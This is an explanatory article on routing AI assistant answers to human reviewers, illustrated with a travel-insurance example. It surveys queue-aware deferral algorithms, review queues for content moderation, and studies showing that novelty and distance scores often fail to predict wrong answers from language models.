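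For the insurer, a review costs $4 and an error costs $40. When the queue is empty early in the morning, the threshold is close to 90%. By the afternoon, the queue may be so long that adding a query causes $6 worth of extra waiting for that customer and later ones. Deferral then costs $10, and the threshold falls to 75%. The system would review an answer with an 80% chance of being correct in the morning but release the same answer in the afternoon.

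KL-PBD calculates M(b) by working backwards from the last query. It starts with the cost of clearing the queue at the end, then calculates the cost of releasing or deferring in each earlier round, assuming the system makes the best choices afterwards. Saketos and colleagues prove that M(b) never falls as the queue gets longer, so for each agreement level there is a queue length at which the system stops deferring.

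Pessimism can have the opposite of its intended effect. If the system underestimates its accuracy, it predicts that more of the later queries will need review. Each place in the queue then looks more valuable, so the system may release an answer that the best policy would defer. Much of the difficulty in the proofs comes from bounding the loss from these mistakes.

Simulations with made-up accuracy levels show how much the threshold depends on the reviewer's speed. An error cost eight times as much as a review. When the reviewer finished a waiting query in only 20% of rounds, the average threshold was 27%, and customers got the right answer 77% of the time. When the same assistant had a reviewer who finished every query before the next round, the threshold was 87.5%, and 99% of answers were right.

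### How quickly KL-PBD can learn

Regret here is the algorithm's expected cost minus the expected cost of the best policy given the accuracy at every level from the start. Both policies handle the same queue. Saketos and colleagues prove two bounds on regret, where K is the number of levels.

If the accuracy at each level either exactly equals one of the thresholds that the best policy might use or is at least γ away from all of them, regret is O(K log T / γ), where K is the number of levels and T is the number of queries. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 queries raises log T by only 25%.

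Without any assumption about the gap, regret is Õ(√(KT)), where the tilde means the expression omits logarithmic factors. With four times as many queries, this bound on total regret doubles, so the bound on average regret per query halves.

A simple case shows where both bounds come from. Suppose reviewers finish immediately, the threshold is 50%, and the accuracy at some level is 50% plus a small gap δ. The divergence is then about 2δ², so the lower bound passes the threshold after roughly (ln T + ln ln T)/(2δ²) reviews. Each review wastes the equivalent of δ errors, because releasing the answer would have been slightly better. With T = 200,000 and a gap of 8 percentage points, the algorithm needs about 1,150 reviews at this level and wastes the equivalent of 92 errors.

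With a gap of a quarter of a point, it would need more than a million reviews and never collects that many, but each mistaken deferral adds almost no regret. Regret is therefore highest at levels with a moderate gap, large enough to matter but too small to detect quickly. In a simulation with ten levels, regret was 250 for a gap of 0.25 points, about 1,600 for a gap of 1.9 points, and 235 for a gap of 15 points.

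Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that these growth rates are close to the best possible. In general, any algorithm that does well on every problem must have regret that grows with log T and 1/γ, and the √(KT) rate is optimal in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

The dependence on K matters if the insurer wants to treat topics separately. With ten replies per query, there are 11 agreement levels. If the insurer uses the same levels for all topics, the average can hide a high error rate on ferry cancellations. If it keeps separate levels for 20 topics, it has 220 levels, and the worst-case bound is about 4.5 times as high. It could sensibly compromise by separating only the topics that already have many reviews or are especially likely to differ from the rest.

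### Results on three sets of questions

The experiments used small Qwen models on GSM8K, NuminaMath and MedMCQA. Each run drew 100,000 questions at random from one dataset. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per query for each round of waiting. The reviewer finished a waiting query in 35% of rounds, and the queue could hold eight queries. The reviews came from the answer key, so they were always right.

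The table compares four algorithms that all account for the queue. One learns nothing and treats sample agreement as calibrated. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. The numbers are average regrets over 100 runs.

| Model and dataset | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Agreement treated as calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
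| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

Learning helped most on MedMCQA, where agreement was almost useless as a score. Even unanimous answers were often wrong, and when agreement was below 100%, accuracy barely varied with it. Treating the score as calibrated led to 64 times the regret of KL-PBD+ for the larger model and 20 times for the smaller. It led to 26 and 14 times the regret of the original KL-PBD, respectively.

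The calibrated reading wrongly treats unanimous answers as certain to be right and answers with low agreement as almost certain to be wrong. With two queries waiting, the best policy for the smaller model released MedMCQA answers with agreement above 5%. Halfway through a run, KL-PBD was still deferring answers with agreement up to 30%, because it didn't yet have enough reviews to rule out a lower accuracy.

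On the mathematics questions, agreement was much more informative, and KL-PBD's caution sometimes added more regret than it prevented. In three of the nine combinations, including one with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rule that learned nothing had lower regret than KL-PBD. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, it even had lower regret than KL-PBD+ (102 against 115). But a rule that doesn't learn keeps making the same mistakes, and after 200,000 queries its regret on those problems had doubled to 204, while that of KL-PBD+ was 138.

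KL-PBD+ replaces the limit ln T + ln ln T with ln(O/N), where O is the number of queries that have arrived at a level and N is the number that reviewers have checked. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the first two answers at a level are right, which makes the lower bound √(2/O). When the third query arrives, the bound is 0.82, so the system releases the answer. When the fifth arrives, the bound has fallen to 0.63, so the system sends that answer to a reviewer. KL-PBD+ therefore releases answers early, after few reviews, but resumes reviewing a level when too many unchecked answers have accumulated. The regret guarantees above are for KL-PBD, so the evidence for this variant comes mainly from the experiments.

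A more accurate assistant also yields fewer reviewed answers to learn from. Halfway through a run on GSM8K, KL-PBD had 9,901 review results for Qwen3-0.6B but only 2,649 for the more accurate Qwen3-4B. With fewer results, KL-PBD's lower bounds were looser, and it kept deferring some answers that the best policy would have released.

Ignoring the queue often led to higher regret than ignoring the calibration problem. Saketos and colleagues tested two bandit algorithms that learned the accuracy at each level but deferred as if reviews were immediate. With Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA and a reviewer who finished a query in 20% of rounds, the queue was full 41% to 56% of the time, and regret was more than 200 times that of KL-PBD+. When reviews were immediate, each algorithm did about as well as its queue-aware counterpart.

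These results depend on the accuracy at each level staying constant, as it did during each run, so an operator that updates its model would have to discount or discard its old reviews. The models were also small, and an operator would need to repeat the calibration check for a current one. The selective-feedback trap doesn't depend on model size, however, because it arises from the choice of which answers to check.

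### A queue for posts that are already online

Content moderation differs from the insurer's problem because a wrong decision does harm while it waits for review. In Lykouris and Weng's model, software keeps or removes each post, decides whether to send it to the review queue, and then picks the next post for the reviewers. A post stays online or offline until a reviewer reverses the decision. The insurer would face a similar problem if it sent every draft immediately and corrected the wrong ones later.

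A fixed threshold can waste the reviewers' time in such a system. Suppose one post arrives every minute, the software gives every post the same risk score, and people view each post only during its first 400 minutes. The reviewers need two minutes per post. If the score is below the threshold, the reviewers have nothing to do. If it is above the threshold, every post joins the queue. After 400 minutes, 200 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait another 400 minutes. By then nobody is viewing it, so the review prevents no harm.

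An algorithm called BACID instead weighs the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed against the length of the queue. Let r be the expected loss per minute from the software's decision and ℓ the post's lifetime, so that rℓ is the expected loss if nobody reviews it. BACID admits the post if

β·r·ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime.

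If r is 0.5 in the example, β is 0.05 and the left-hand side is 10. The queue then never holds more than 11 posts, so the wait is about 22 minutes instead of hundreds. The reviewers also rarely run out of work. If another type had twice the expected loss, BACID would let its queue grow about twice as long. BACID gives the next review to the type with the largest product of queue length and reviewing speed.

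Making all lifetimes 100 times as long can raise the average regret of a fixed threshold 100-fold. When conditions don't change over time, BACID's bound rises only about tenfold, because it grows with √ℓₘₐₓ. No fixed, non-random policy can improve on this square-root growth in every case.

### When an uncertain answer is worth more than a risky one

BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post is on average. If it has to learn this from reviews, the obvious approach is to use an upper confidence bound on r. A type with few reviews then gets a high estimated loss and is more likely to join the queue. The insurer's upper-bound rule makes the same adjustment.

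Learning from reviewed answers can fail when reviewers are scarce. Suppose half of all text posts are harmful and cost 1 per minute each, while the other half bring a benefit of 1 per minute each. Suppose also that 95% of videos are harmful, but the software doesn't know this. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long as videos. An unreviewed text post has an expected loss of 0.5 per minute, so its expected loss over its lifetime is 48 times the highest possible loss from a video. The text queue therefore stays longer, and the reviewers always pick from it, so the software never learns that most videos are harmful.

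With very high probability, they never review a video. The software has no evidence that videos are harmful, so it leaves them all online, at an average loss of 0.95 per minute for each. A few reviews would have shown that it should remove them all, which would reduce the loss to 0.05. By contrast, reviewing a text post corrects that post but doesn't help predict whether the next one is harmful. The upper bound accounts for the harm from the current post but not for what the system would learn about later posts by reviewing it.

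OLBACID fixes this with a separate queue for informative cases. A post joins that queue if the confidence interval for the average harm of its type extends from below −γ to above γ, where negative values mean the type is mostly beneficial. It is then still unclear whether to keep or remove posts of this type, and the choice could matter. The queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. All other posts go through BACID's usual rule with the upper confidence bound.

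The margin γ keeps the special queue from filling up with posts for which neither default is much better than the other. Once the interval for text posts lies within γ of zero on at least one side, the software stops requesting labels for them. The number of posts entering the special queue grows at most logarithmically with the time horizon, so the queue takes a shrinking share of the reviewers' time.

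The insurer could use the same idea to divide its 500 daily reviews. If the interval for a type's error rate lies entirely above or below 10%, more labels would probably not change how the insurer handles that type. If the interval includes 10%, as it does for pet travel after ten reviews, the next label is more valuable. The insurer could reserve a few reviews a day for such types and use the rest for the answers most likely to be wrong.

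When there are many types, estimating each one separately would require too many reviews. An extension of OLBACID describes each type by a list of features and uses the same linear confidence width as LinUCB, so a review of one type also informs the estimates for similar types. Meta had already used bandits for moderation review, as Avadhanula and colleagues described in 2022. In simulations based on online comments, Lykouris and Weng's approach made substantially fewer classification errors than existing moderation practice.

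### A chatbot whose failures are visible

The algorithms described so far learn about the assistant only from human reviews. In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) study a service in which the system learns from the chatbot's own attempts. Each task belongs to a known type. The chatbot either resolves the task or fails, and the system observes the outcome at once. A failed task joins the human queue for its type.

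Their policy, UCB-DPP, makes two decisions in each round: whether to spend resources on the chatbot, and which queue the human agent should serve. DPP stands for "drift-plus-penalty", a method that minimizes a weighted sum of queue growth and current cost. The policy turns the chatbot on for a task of type k if

rₖ·p̄ₖ·Qₖ ≥ V

Here Qₖ is the number of such tasks waiting, rₖ is the penalty for leaving one unfinished, and p̄ₖ is an upper confidence bound on the chatbot's chance of success. V is the weight the operator gives to chatbot costs. The human agent serves the queue with the largest product of penalty, length and an optimistic estimate of the agent's speed.

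For example, with a planned horizon of 10,000 tasks, the recommended V is √10,000 = 100. If the penalty is 2 and the chatbot might succeed 80% of the time, the system turns the chatbot on once 63 such tasks are waiting. When fewer are waiting, it sends new tasks straight to the human queue. As in KL-PBD, a longer queue leads to more automation.

But UCB-DPP uses an optimistic estimate of the chatbot, while KL-PBD uses a pessimistic estimate of the assistant, because they get their evidence from different actions. UCB-DPP learns whether the chatbot can handle a task only by letting it try, so a high estimate leads to more data. KL-PBD learns whether an answer was right only if it holds the answer for review, so a low estimate leads to more data. In both cases, the confidence bound favors the action that will correct it if it is wrong.

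UCB-DPP could make the selective-feedback problem worse if the operator can't see when answers fail. Suppose the insurer counted a query as resolved whenever the customer left the chat without asking for a person. The customer with the missed connection would have left happy after being wrongly told that her policy covered her loss, and the software would have recorded a success. The estimate for such questions would rise with every convincing wrong answer. UCB-DPP is better suited to tasks with a reliable check, such as a password reset, where the operator can confirm that the user logged in.

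Montanari and colleagues prove that regret is O(K√(T log T)), where K is the number of task types, and that the human queues grow more slowly than the number of tasks. Both results require enough spare capacity. In their simulation with five task types, the human agent's workload would have been about 2.5 times capacity without the chatbot and 68% of capacity with the chatbot always on.

UCB-DPP had lower regret than three simpler policies, including one that used the same rule with plain averages instead of optimistic estimates. The other two kept the chatbot always on or always off and ignored the queues when assigning the human agent, so they were easy to beat. The test used invented success rates and no real customers. It also assumed that the chance of success rises in proportion to the resources spent on the chatbot, which is why the best choice is always to spend the maximum or nothing.

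### Correcting what the expert says

Response-Aware UCB, an algorithm by Montreuil and colleagues, corrects experts' numerical answers. The insurer could use it for lost suitcases if a reviewer usually values them 20% too high and receipts later show the true value of every claim.

The system chooses a correction function before it asks the expert. After the expert answers, the system applies this function to the difference between the answer and its own prediction to correct the answer. In the experiments, the function was a cubic polynomial. Its constant term can remove a steady bias, its linear term can scale down an expert who overreacts, and its quadratic and cubic terms let the adjustment depend on the size of the disagreement.

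The system fits one correction to each expert's answers and another to all experts' answers together. For each expert, it starts by weighting the two equally, then gives more weight to whichever has better predicted that expert's errors. The shared correction helps with a new expert, about whom there is little data, while the individual one preserves what the system has learned about an expert who returns after an absence.

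Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total extra loss from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchased answers. The algorithm can therefore account for this loss by widening its confidence intervals by a limited amount. It also gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar situations, where one misleading result could distort the estimate most. Its regret is at most on the order of √T log T.

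On the four test streams, the algorithm's average cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best method that left the experts' answers unchanged. Most of this advantage seems to come from correcting the answers, not from better decisions about when to ask. On the Jena and Delhi weather datasets, the algorithm consulted an expert in every scored round. A simpler bandit with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four streams.

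On the Jena data, the algorithm queried less often as the fee rose, from 96% of rounds at the original fee to 0.1% at 50 times that fee. Its cost advantage over the best competitor also nearly disappeared. Its cost was 3.71 against the competitor's 4.02 at the original fee, and 4.17 against 4.18 at the higher one.

This method could suit the insurer's claim values, but not most of its written replies, because a wrong statement about coverage has no fixed bias to subtract. The tests used simulated sensors and forecasting models as experts, and a human reviewer's errors may be less regular than theirs.

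## Why unfamiliar queries are often answered correctly

A rule that defers on the confidence width sends unfamiliar queries to review, because the width measures distance from reviewed queries. Each step in the intuitive argument for this rule can fail: that a novel query has little similar past data, that little data means a poor estimate, and that a poor estimate means a wrong answer.

### From few data to a wrong answer

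Whether a query is unfamiliar depends on what counts as similar. Suppose a customer of the travel insurer asks about a didgeridoo that an airline crushed. Nobody has asked about a didgeridoo before, so software that compares wording may rate the question as unlike any earlier one. But the type of item doesn't affect the answer, because the policy has one rule for all personal items worth less than $500, and the assistant has already applied it correctly to suitcases, prams and cameras.

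A model can also answer a query well when its training data contain few similar examples. For instance, a model that has learned to multiply can find the product of two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. If a topic follows a general rule, data about other topics may be enough to answer questions about it. Data on the topic itself matter most when the topic is an exception to the rule.

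The assistant can answer a query correctly even when the insurer has a poor estimate of how often such answers are wrong. The answer is the assistant's best guess at what the policy says. If reviewers have never checked an answer about musical instruments, the insurer's estimate for those answers is poor, but that has no effect on the answer the assistant gives.

The insurer can still estimate the error rate on a new topic from its experience with earlier ones. If it has added 20 topics, and the assistant's error rate on them averaged 9% when they were new, then 9% is a reasonable guess for the next one without further information. Releasing an answer without review would then cost $3.60 on average, slightly less than a $4 review, so a review would be worthwhile only because of what the insurer could learn from it.

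### Three sets of past data

A query can be novel relative to the model's pre-training data, its fine-tuning data or the log of reviewed queries. Novelty relative to the pre-training data, the huge collection of text from which a language model first learns, is most directly linked to wrong answers. If that text contains almost nothing about a subject, the model may lack the facts it needs.

However, an operator can rarely measure it. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, point out that pre-training data are extremely large and usually not public. They add that a model's performance would probably vary even on its own pre-training data, and could be low for some tasks. A model can therefore have difficulty with a subject that is common in its data.

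A query's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its wording a low probability, is a rough measure of how unfamiliar the query is. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores like this could predict if a model would answer correctly before it wrote anything. For Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62 on trivia questions, 0.58 on science questions and 0.54 on school arithmetic. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also asked the model whether it could answer each question, and the probability it gave to "yes" was a slightly better predictor on trivia and science but no better on arithmetic.

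Fine-tuning data are the smaller set of examples a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular task. A query can be unlike all of them and still be easy, because the model keeps much of what it learned in pre-training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the insurer's model on English conversations, and a customer writes in Portuguese. The query is unlike the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training data may include millions of pages in Portuguese.

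The confidence width is measured against the log of reviewed queries. A model can excel at a topic no reviewer has seen, so the width can be large for a question in Portuguese even if the assistant's Portuguese answers are excellent.

A model can answer a query correctly even when the topic is missing from its pre-training data, if the software gives it the relevant documents. For example, the training data can't include a policy the insurer has just launched, but the assistant may be able to answer questions about it correctly by reading the policy text.

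### Novel or familiar, right or wrong

The table gives an example of each combination, with novelty measured against the review log.

| | The assistant's answer is right | The assistant's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel query** | "The airline crushed my didgeridoo. Can I claim for it?" The general rule for personal items applies. | "An avalanche closed my ski resort. Can I get a refund?" The assistant applies the usual weather exclusion, but the new winter-sports policy has a special clause. |
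| **Familiar query** | "How do I change my address?" The assistant gives the usual instructions. | "My first flight was late and I missed the second." The assistant overlooks that the customer booked the flights separately. |

A rule that sends novel queries to human reviewers catches the mistake about the avalanche. But it also sends the didgeridoo query for review unnecessarily and releases the wrong answer about the missed connection.

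How well the rule works depends on how many queries fall into each cell. Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 daily queries are novel, and 15% of the answers to them are wrong, about twice the 7.6% rate for the other queries. The assistant still answers 425 of the 500 novel queries correctly, and 725 of the day's 800 errors are in familiar queries. If reviewers spend the whole day on novel queries, they see 75 errors, which is more than the 40 they would see in a random sample but far fewer than the 200 they would see using the decent score in the earlier example. Reviewing novel queries would match that score only if 40% of the answers to them were wrong.

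### An outlier detector as a deferral rule

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested whether detecting unfamiliar questions is a good way to decide which ones to answer. They used BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out words from the passage. Each test had 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as one about news articles.

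The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly. On the other datasets, which were unfamiliar, it answered 18% to 48% correctly, with an average of 39%. If the system had declined every unfamiliar question, it would have withheld many correct answers.

The researchers compared several scores by how many questions the system could answer while getting 80% or 90% of its answers right:

| Score used to accept answers | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
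|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outlier detector predicted whether a question came from SQuAD, while the calibrator predicted whether the model's answer was right. The detector and the best calibrator were the same kind of classifier, trained on the same mixture of SQuAD and a second dataset, which was always different from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. They used the same seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The 18-point difference in coverage at 80% accuracy therefore came from what they had learned to predict.

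The outlier detector had no basis for separating right answers from wrong ones within either group, and even a perfect detector would have had this problem. A perfect detector that accepted every SQuAD question, plus as many randomly chosen unfamiliar ones as the 80% target allowed, would have answered only about 51% of the questions. The calibrator accepted roughly 36% of the unfamiliar questions, and 60% of the answers to those were correct.

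Some unfamiliar questions were easy. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 correct answers to which the calibrator had wrongly given very low confidence. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that was unfamiliar because its questions are supposed to require combining several facts. In 65% of these cases, the correct answer was the only phrase in the passage that could plausibly answer the question, so the model didn't need to combine facts to find it.

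Novelty still helped when the calibrator combined it with confidence. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so a system that applied the same confidence threshold to both would accept too many answers to unfamiliar questions. The calibrator could partly correct for this because passage length differed between datasets. Removing passage length reduced the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Removing the model's probabilities instead reduced it to 24.6%.

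The percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, which learn from far more varied text than BERT did. But the comparison between the detector and the calibrator doesn't depend on how strong the model is. For finding wrong answers, a score trained to predict which answers were wrong has an advantage over one trained to detect unusual questions.

### When distance fails to detect novelty

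A distance score can also fail to distinguish novel queries from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. For each picture, they took the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before it picks a class, and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the features of the training pictures. The AUROC for telling dogs from familiar pictures was 0.537, barely better than chance.

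Training rewards a network only for features that help it tell its classes apart. A network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks can identify cats by their fur and ears, but dogs have those too. Training didn't reward it for learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, so it places the two close together, and no distance formula can recover a difference that is missing from the features.

Even when the features do contain the difference, a distance can obscure it, because it combines hundreds of features, most of which may be irrelevant to the novelty. Li and colleagues tested four larger classifiers and kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed the novel images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others. To choose the right directions, an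 operator would need examples of the novelty it hopes to detect.

Text embeddings are trained differently, so the 0.537 figure doesn't apply to them. But they can also be similar for queries that the policy treats differently, such as "My flight was cancelled" and "I cancelled my flight".

### New varieties and new categories

Whether a model gets an unfamiliar input wrong depends partly on whether it can give the right answer at all. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. The classifier may correctly recognize an ape of a breed missing from its training data, but it can't correctly classify a meerkat because its only possible answers are "ape" and "bear".

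They criticize researchers who claim to detect a classifier's failures but score methods on detecting outliers. Under such a test, a method gets credit for rejecting an unfamiliar ape even if the classifier identified it correctly, and for accepting a familiar bear even if the classifier mistook it for an ape.

In their own comparison, they measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds. One test used a model trained to sort pictures into groups, with one type of object in each group missing from the training data. For pictures that included the missing types, the average error rate was 7.0% when the score was the model's highest output probability and 15.8% when it was the Mahalanobis distance. When the novel pictures belonged to none of the model's classes, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in one test (21.9% against 23.8%), but it did worse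 on new species in wildlife photographs (36.0% against 26.7%).

For the insurer, the closest equivalent of the meerkat is a question about a policy that launched yesterday, if the assistant can't read the policy text. The model can write the right answer, but only by luck, so in such cases novelty is a good reason to expect an error. The insurer can identify these cases without measuring any distance, because it knows when it launched the policy and which documents the assistant can read.

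An operator could accept an answer only if it passes both a novelty threshold and a confidence threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers. The novelty score helped considerably when the novel images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. The paper counts every accepted image from outside the known classes as an error. This makes sense for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, because any label it gives such an image is wrong. But an assistant can answer a question about an unfamiliar topic, such as the didgeridoo, correctly, and the same measure would count that answer as an error.

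### Forty-six scores on three language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. They tested 46 uncertainty scores with each of three older open models on four tasks. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

In RAGTruth, the models answered from documents in the prompt, and human annotators marked statements that the documents didn't support. PreciseWikiQA had short factual questions based on Wikipedia. LongWiki questions called for long answers, and an answer counted as an error if it scored below 0.5 on a measure combining accuracy with the amount of supported information. NonExistentRefusal questions were about invented things, and a model failed if its answer treated them as real. Another language model judged the answers in the last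 three tasks.

Three of the scores measured novelty. For each task, the researchers took 1,000 example answers and averaged the model's internal representation over the tokens of each answer. The Mahalanobis distance measured how far a new answer was from the center of these examples. The relative version subtracted the distance from general web text, so an answer counted as novel only if it was unusual for the task in particular. Robust density estimation first compressed the representations, then used a method less sensitive to extreme examples.

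The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations, and robust density estimation was among them in 7. The table compares their AUROC, averaged over the three models, with that of three other scores. Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the model's likely alternative words would have changed the meaning.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
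|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

On RAGTruth, the AUROC of 0.27 is much worse than guessing because right answers were usually more novel than wrong ones. An operator who sent the most novel answers to review would have found fewer errors than one who picked answers at random. Reversing the distance score would have given an AUROC of 0.73, but the operator would need checked answers to know to reverse it. On PreciseWikiQA, the distance score was no better than guessing, even when reversed.

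Agnimo and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that the novelty scores measure how typical an answer is, and a hallucinated answer can look typical because it comes from the same model as a correct one. They say the results may also depend on technical choices, such as the reference data and the network layer. They advise against using these scores by default without testing them on the task.

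The reference examples may also have been part of the problem, because most of these models' answers were wrong. On NonExistentRefusal, Llama 2 7B failed 96% of the time and Mistral 7B failed 94% of the time, so a typical answer in the reference set was a failure and a correct refusal was unusual. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.18 for Llama 2 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B, which failed 83% of the time, the AUROC was about 0.6, inferred from the average in the table. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, but their results are consistent with it.

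Length could have had a similar effect on RAGTruth. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. An average over many tokens usually varies less than an average over a few, so long answers would tend to lie closer to the center of the reference set. The longest and least reliable answers might then have appeared the most familiar when measured by distance.

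The experiment was also limited by its small reference set. The models' internal representations have 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, so 1,000 examples leave most directions without any data. The Mahalanobis distance might have performed better with a larger set. The models are also small and old. The experiment used them because the human annotations in RAGTruth cover specific answers by these models, and because many of the scores require access to a model's internal calculations.

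The test questions also came from the same task as the reference examples, so the results concern only whether unusual answers within a familiar task are more likely to be wrong. They don't show what happens when users ask about an entirely new topic, which is closer to what Kamath and colleagues tested.

No other score was reliable everywhere. For the same model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks had a correlation of only about 0.1. An operator that found a good score for questions about baggage would have to test it again on questions about medical claims.

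### Distances from correct answers

Distance may still predict errors if it is measured from the right examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They first confirmed that distances based on one average representation per answer were mostly no better than random selection. They then calculated a distance for each token before averaging, so that a few unusual tokens could still stand out. They also built the reference set only from answers that were correct or of sufficiently high quality.

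The scores were compared by how much of the possible improvement from removing bad answers each one achieved, with 0 for random removal and 1 for a perfect ordering. Restricting the reference set to good answers consistently raised this measure, by as much as 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and TruthfulQA.

The full method calculates such distances at every layer of the network and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from them. The best versions also use the answer's probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares one of these versions with the answer's probability alone.

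| Dataset | Probability alone | Probability and distances |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The method's gains shrank or disappeared on unfamiliar material. In another test, the researchers trained the regression on every dataset except the one being tested. On MMLU, the combined score fell from 0.82 to 0.68, still well above the score from the answer's probability alone. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.35 to 0.12, well below the 0.28 from probability alone. A different way of combining the two signals was less affected. But a regression trained on familiar topics can be least reliable on novel queries, where an operator might especially want to use it.

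The method also changes what the distance measures. In Agnimo and colleagues' test, the Mahalanobis distance measured how unusual an answer was compared with other answers, whether right or wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how different an answer was from good answers, which requires someone to check the reference answers first. Their distance predicts errors partly because it reflects which past answers were right.

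An insurer that runs its own model could try this with its review log. On most of the datasets, 200 to 500 checked answers gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000, and the insurer's reviewers check 500 a day. But deferral fills the log with answers that looked doubtful, so the insurer would also need to check a random sample of confident ones. An insurer that rents its model usually can't see the model's internal representations and would have to test whether a separate embedding model works as well.

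### Novelty as a reason to collect labels

Novelty can still be a good reason to review a query when the purpose is to learn from the reviewer's label. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator let the model answer 53.7% of questions at 80% accuracy when all the calibrator's labels came from SQuAD, and 56.1% when half came from another dataset. The labels from the second dataset helped even though the unfamiliar test questions came from a third. They helped most when the second and third datasets were similar, for instance when both used passages from web search results.

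Labels from a new topic can also improve the answers themselves. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 examples from SearchQA, the hardest of the unfamiliar datasets, to the model's training data, its accuracy on SearchQA rose from 18% to 60%. Adding 2,000 examples from TriviaQA, another unfamiliar dataset, raised accuracy on it only from 48% to 51%. Knowing that a dataset was unfamiliar wasn't enough to predict how much its labels would help.

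Correcting mistakes and estimating the error rate call for different samples. Suppose volcanic ash closes several airports, and 300 customers ask about it in one day. To correct as many of that day's mistakes as possible, the insurer should review the answers most likely to be wrong, perhaps those with the lowest sample agreement. To estimate the assistant's error rate on the topic, it should pick answers at random. If reviewers check 30 random answers and find no errors, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 9.5%, just below the insurer's 10% threshold. If they find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 40%, and the insurer should review as many of the remaining 270 answers as it can. If reviewers had checked only the 30 answers with the lowest agreement, they could have found 12 errors even if the assistant is usually right on the topic.

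## Why familiar queries can be answered wrongly

The assistant can answer a query about a missed connection wrongly even after reviewers have checked hundreds of answers on the subject. Past reviews are a good guide only if the new query has the same right answer as the queries it resembles and that answer hasn't changed since. Even then, the insurer may learn only the assistant's average error rate, not which answers to hold back.

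### The question has more than one meaning

"How long do I have to make a claim?" is a common question. Suppose the limit is 90 days for medical bills and 21 days for lost baggage, and the customer doesn't say which she means. If most earlier customers were asking about medical bills, the assistant may say 90 days in all ten of its replies. A customer with lost baggage who relies on that answer could miss her deadline, even though the query is familiar and the replies all agree.

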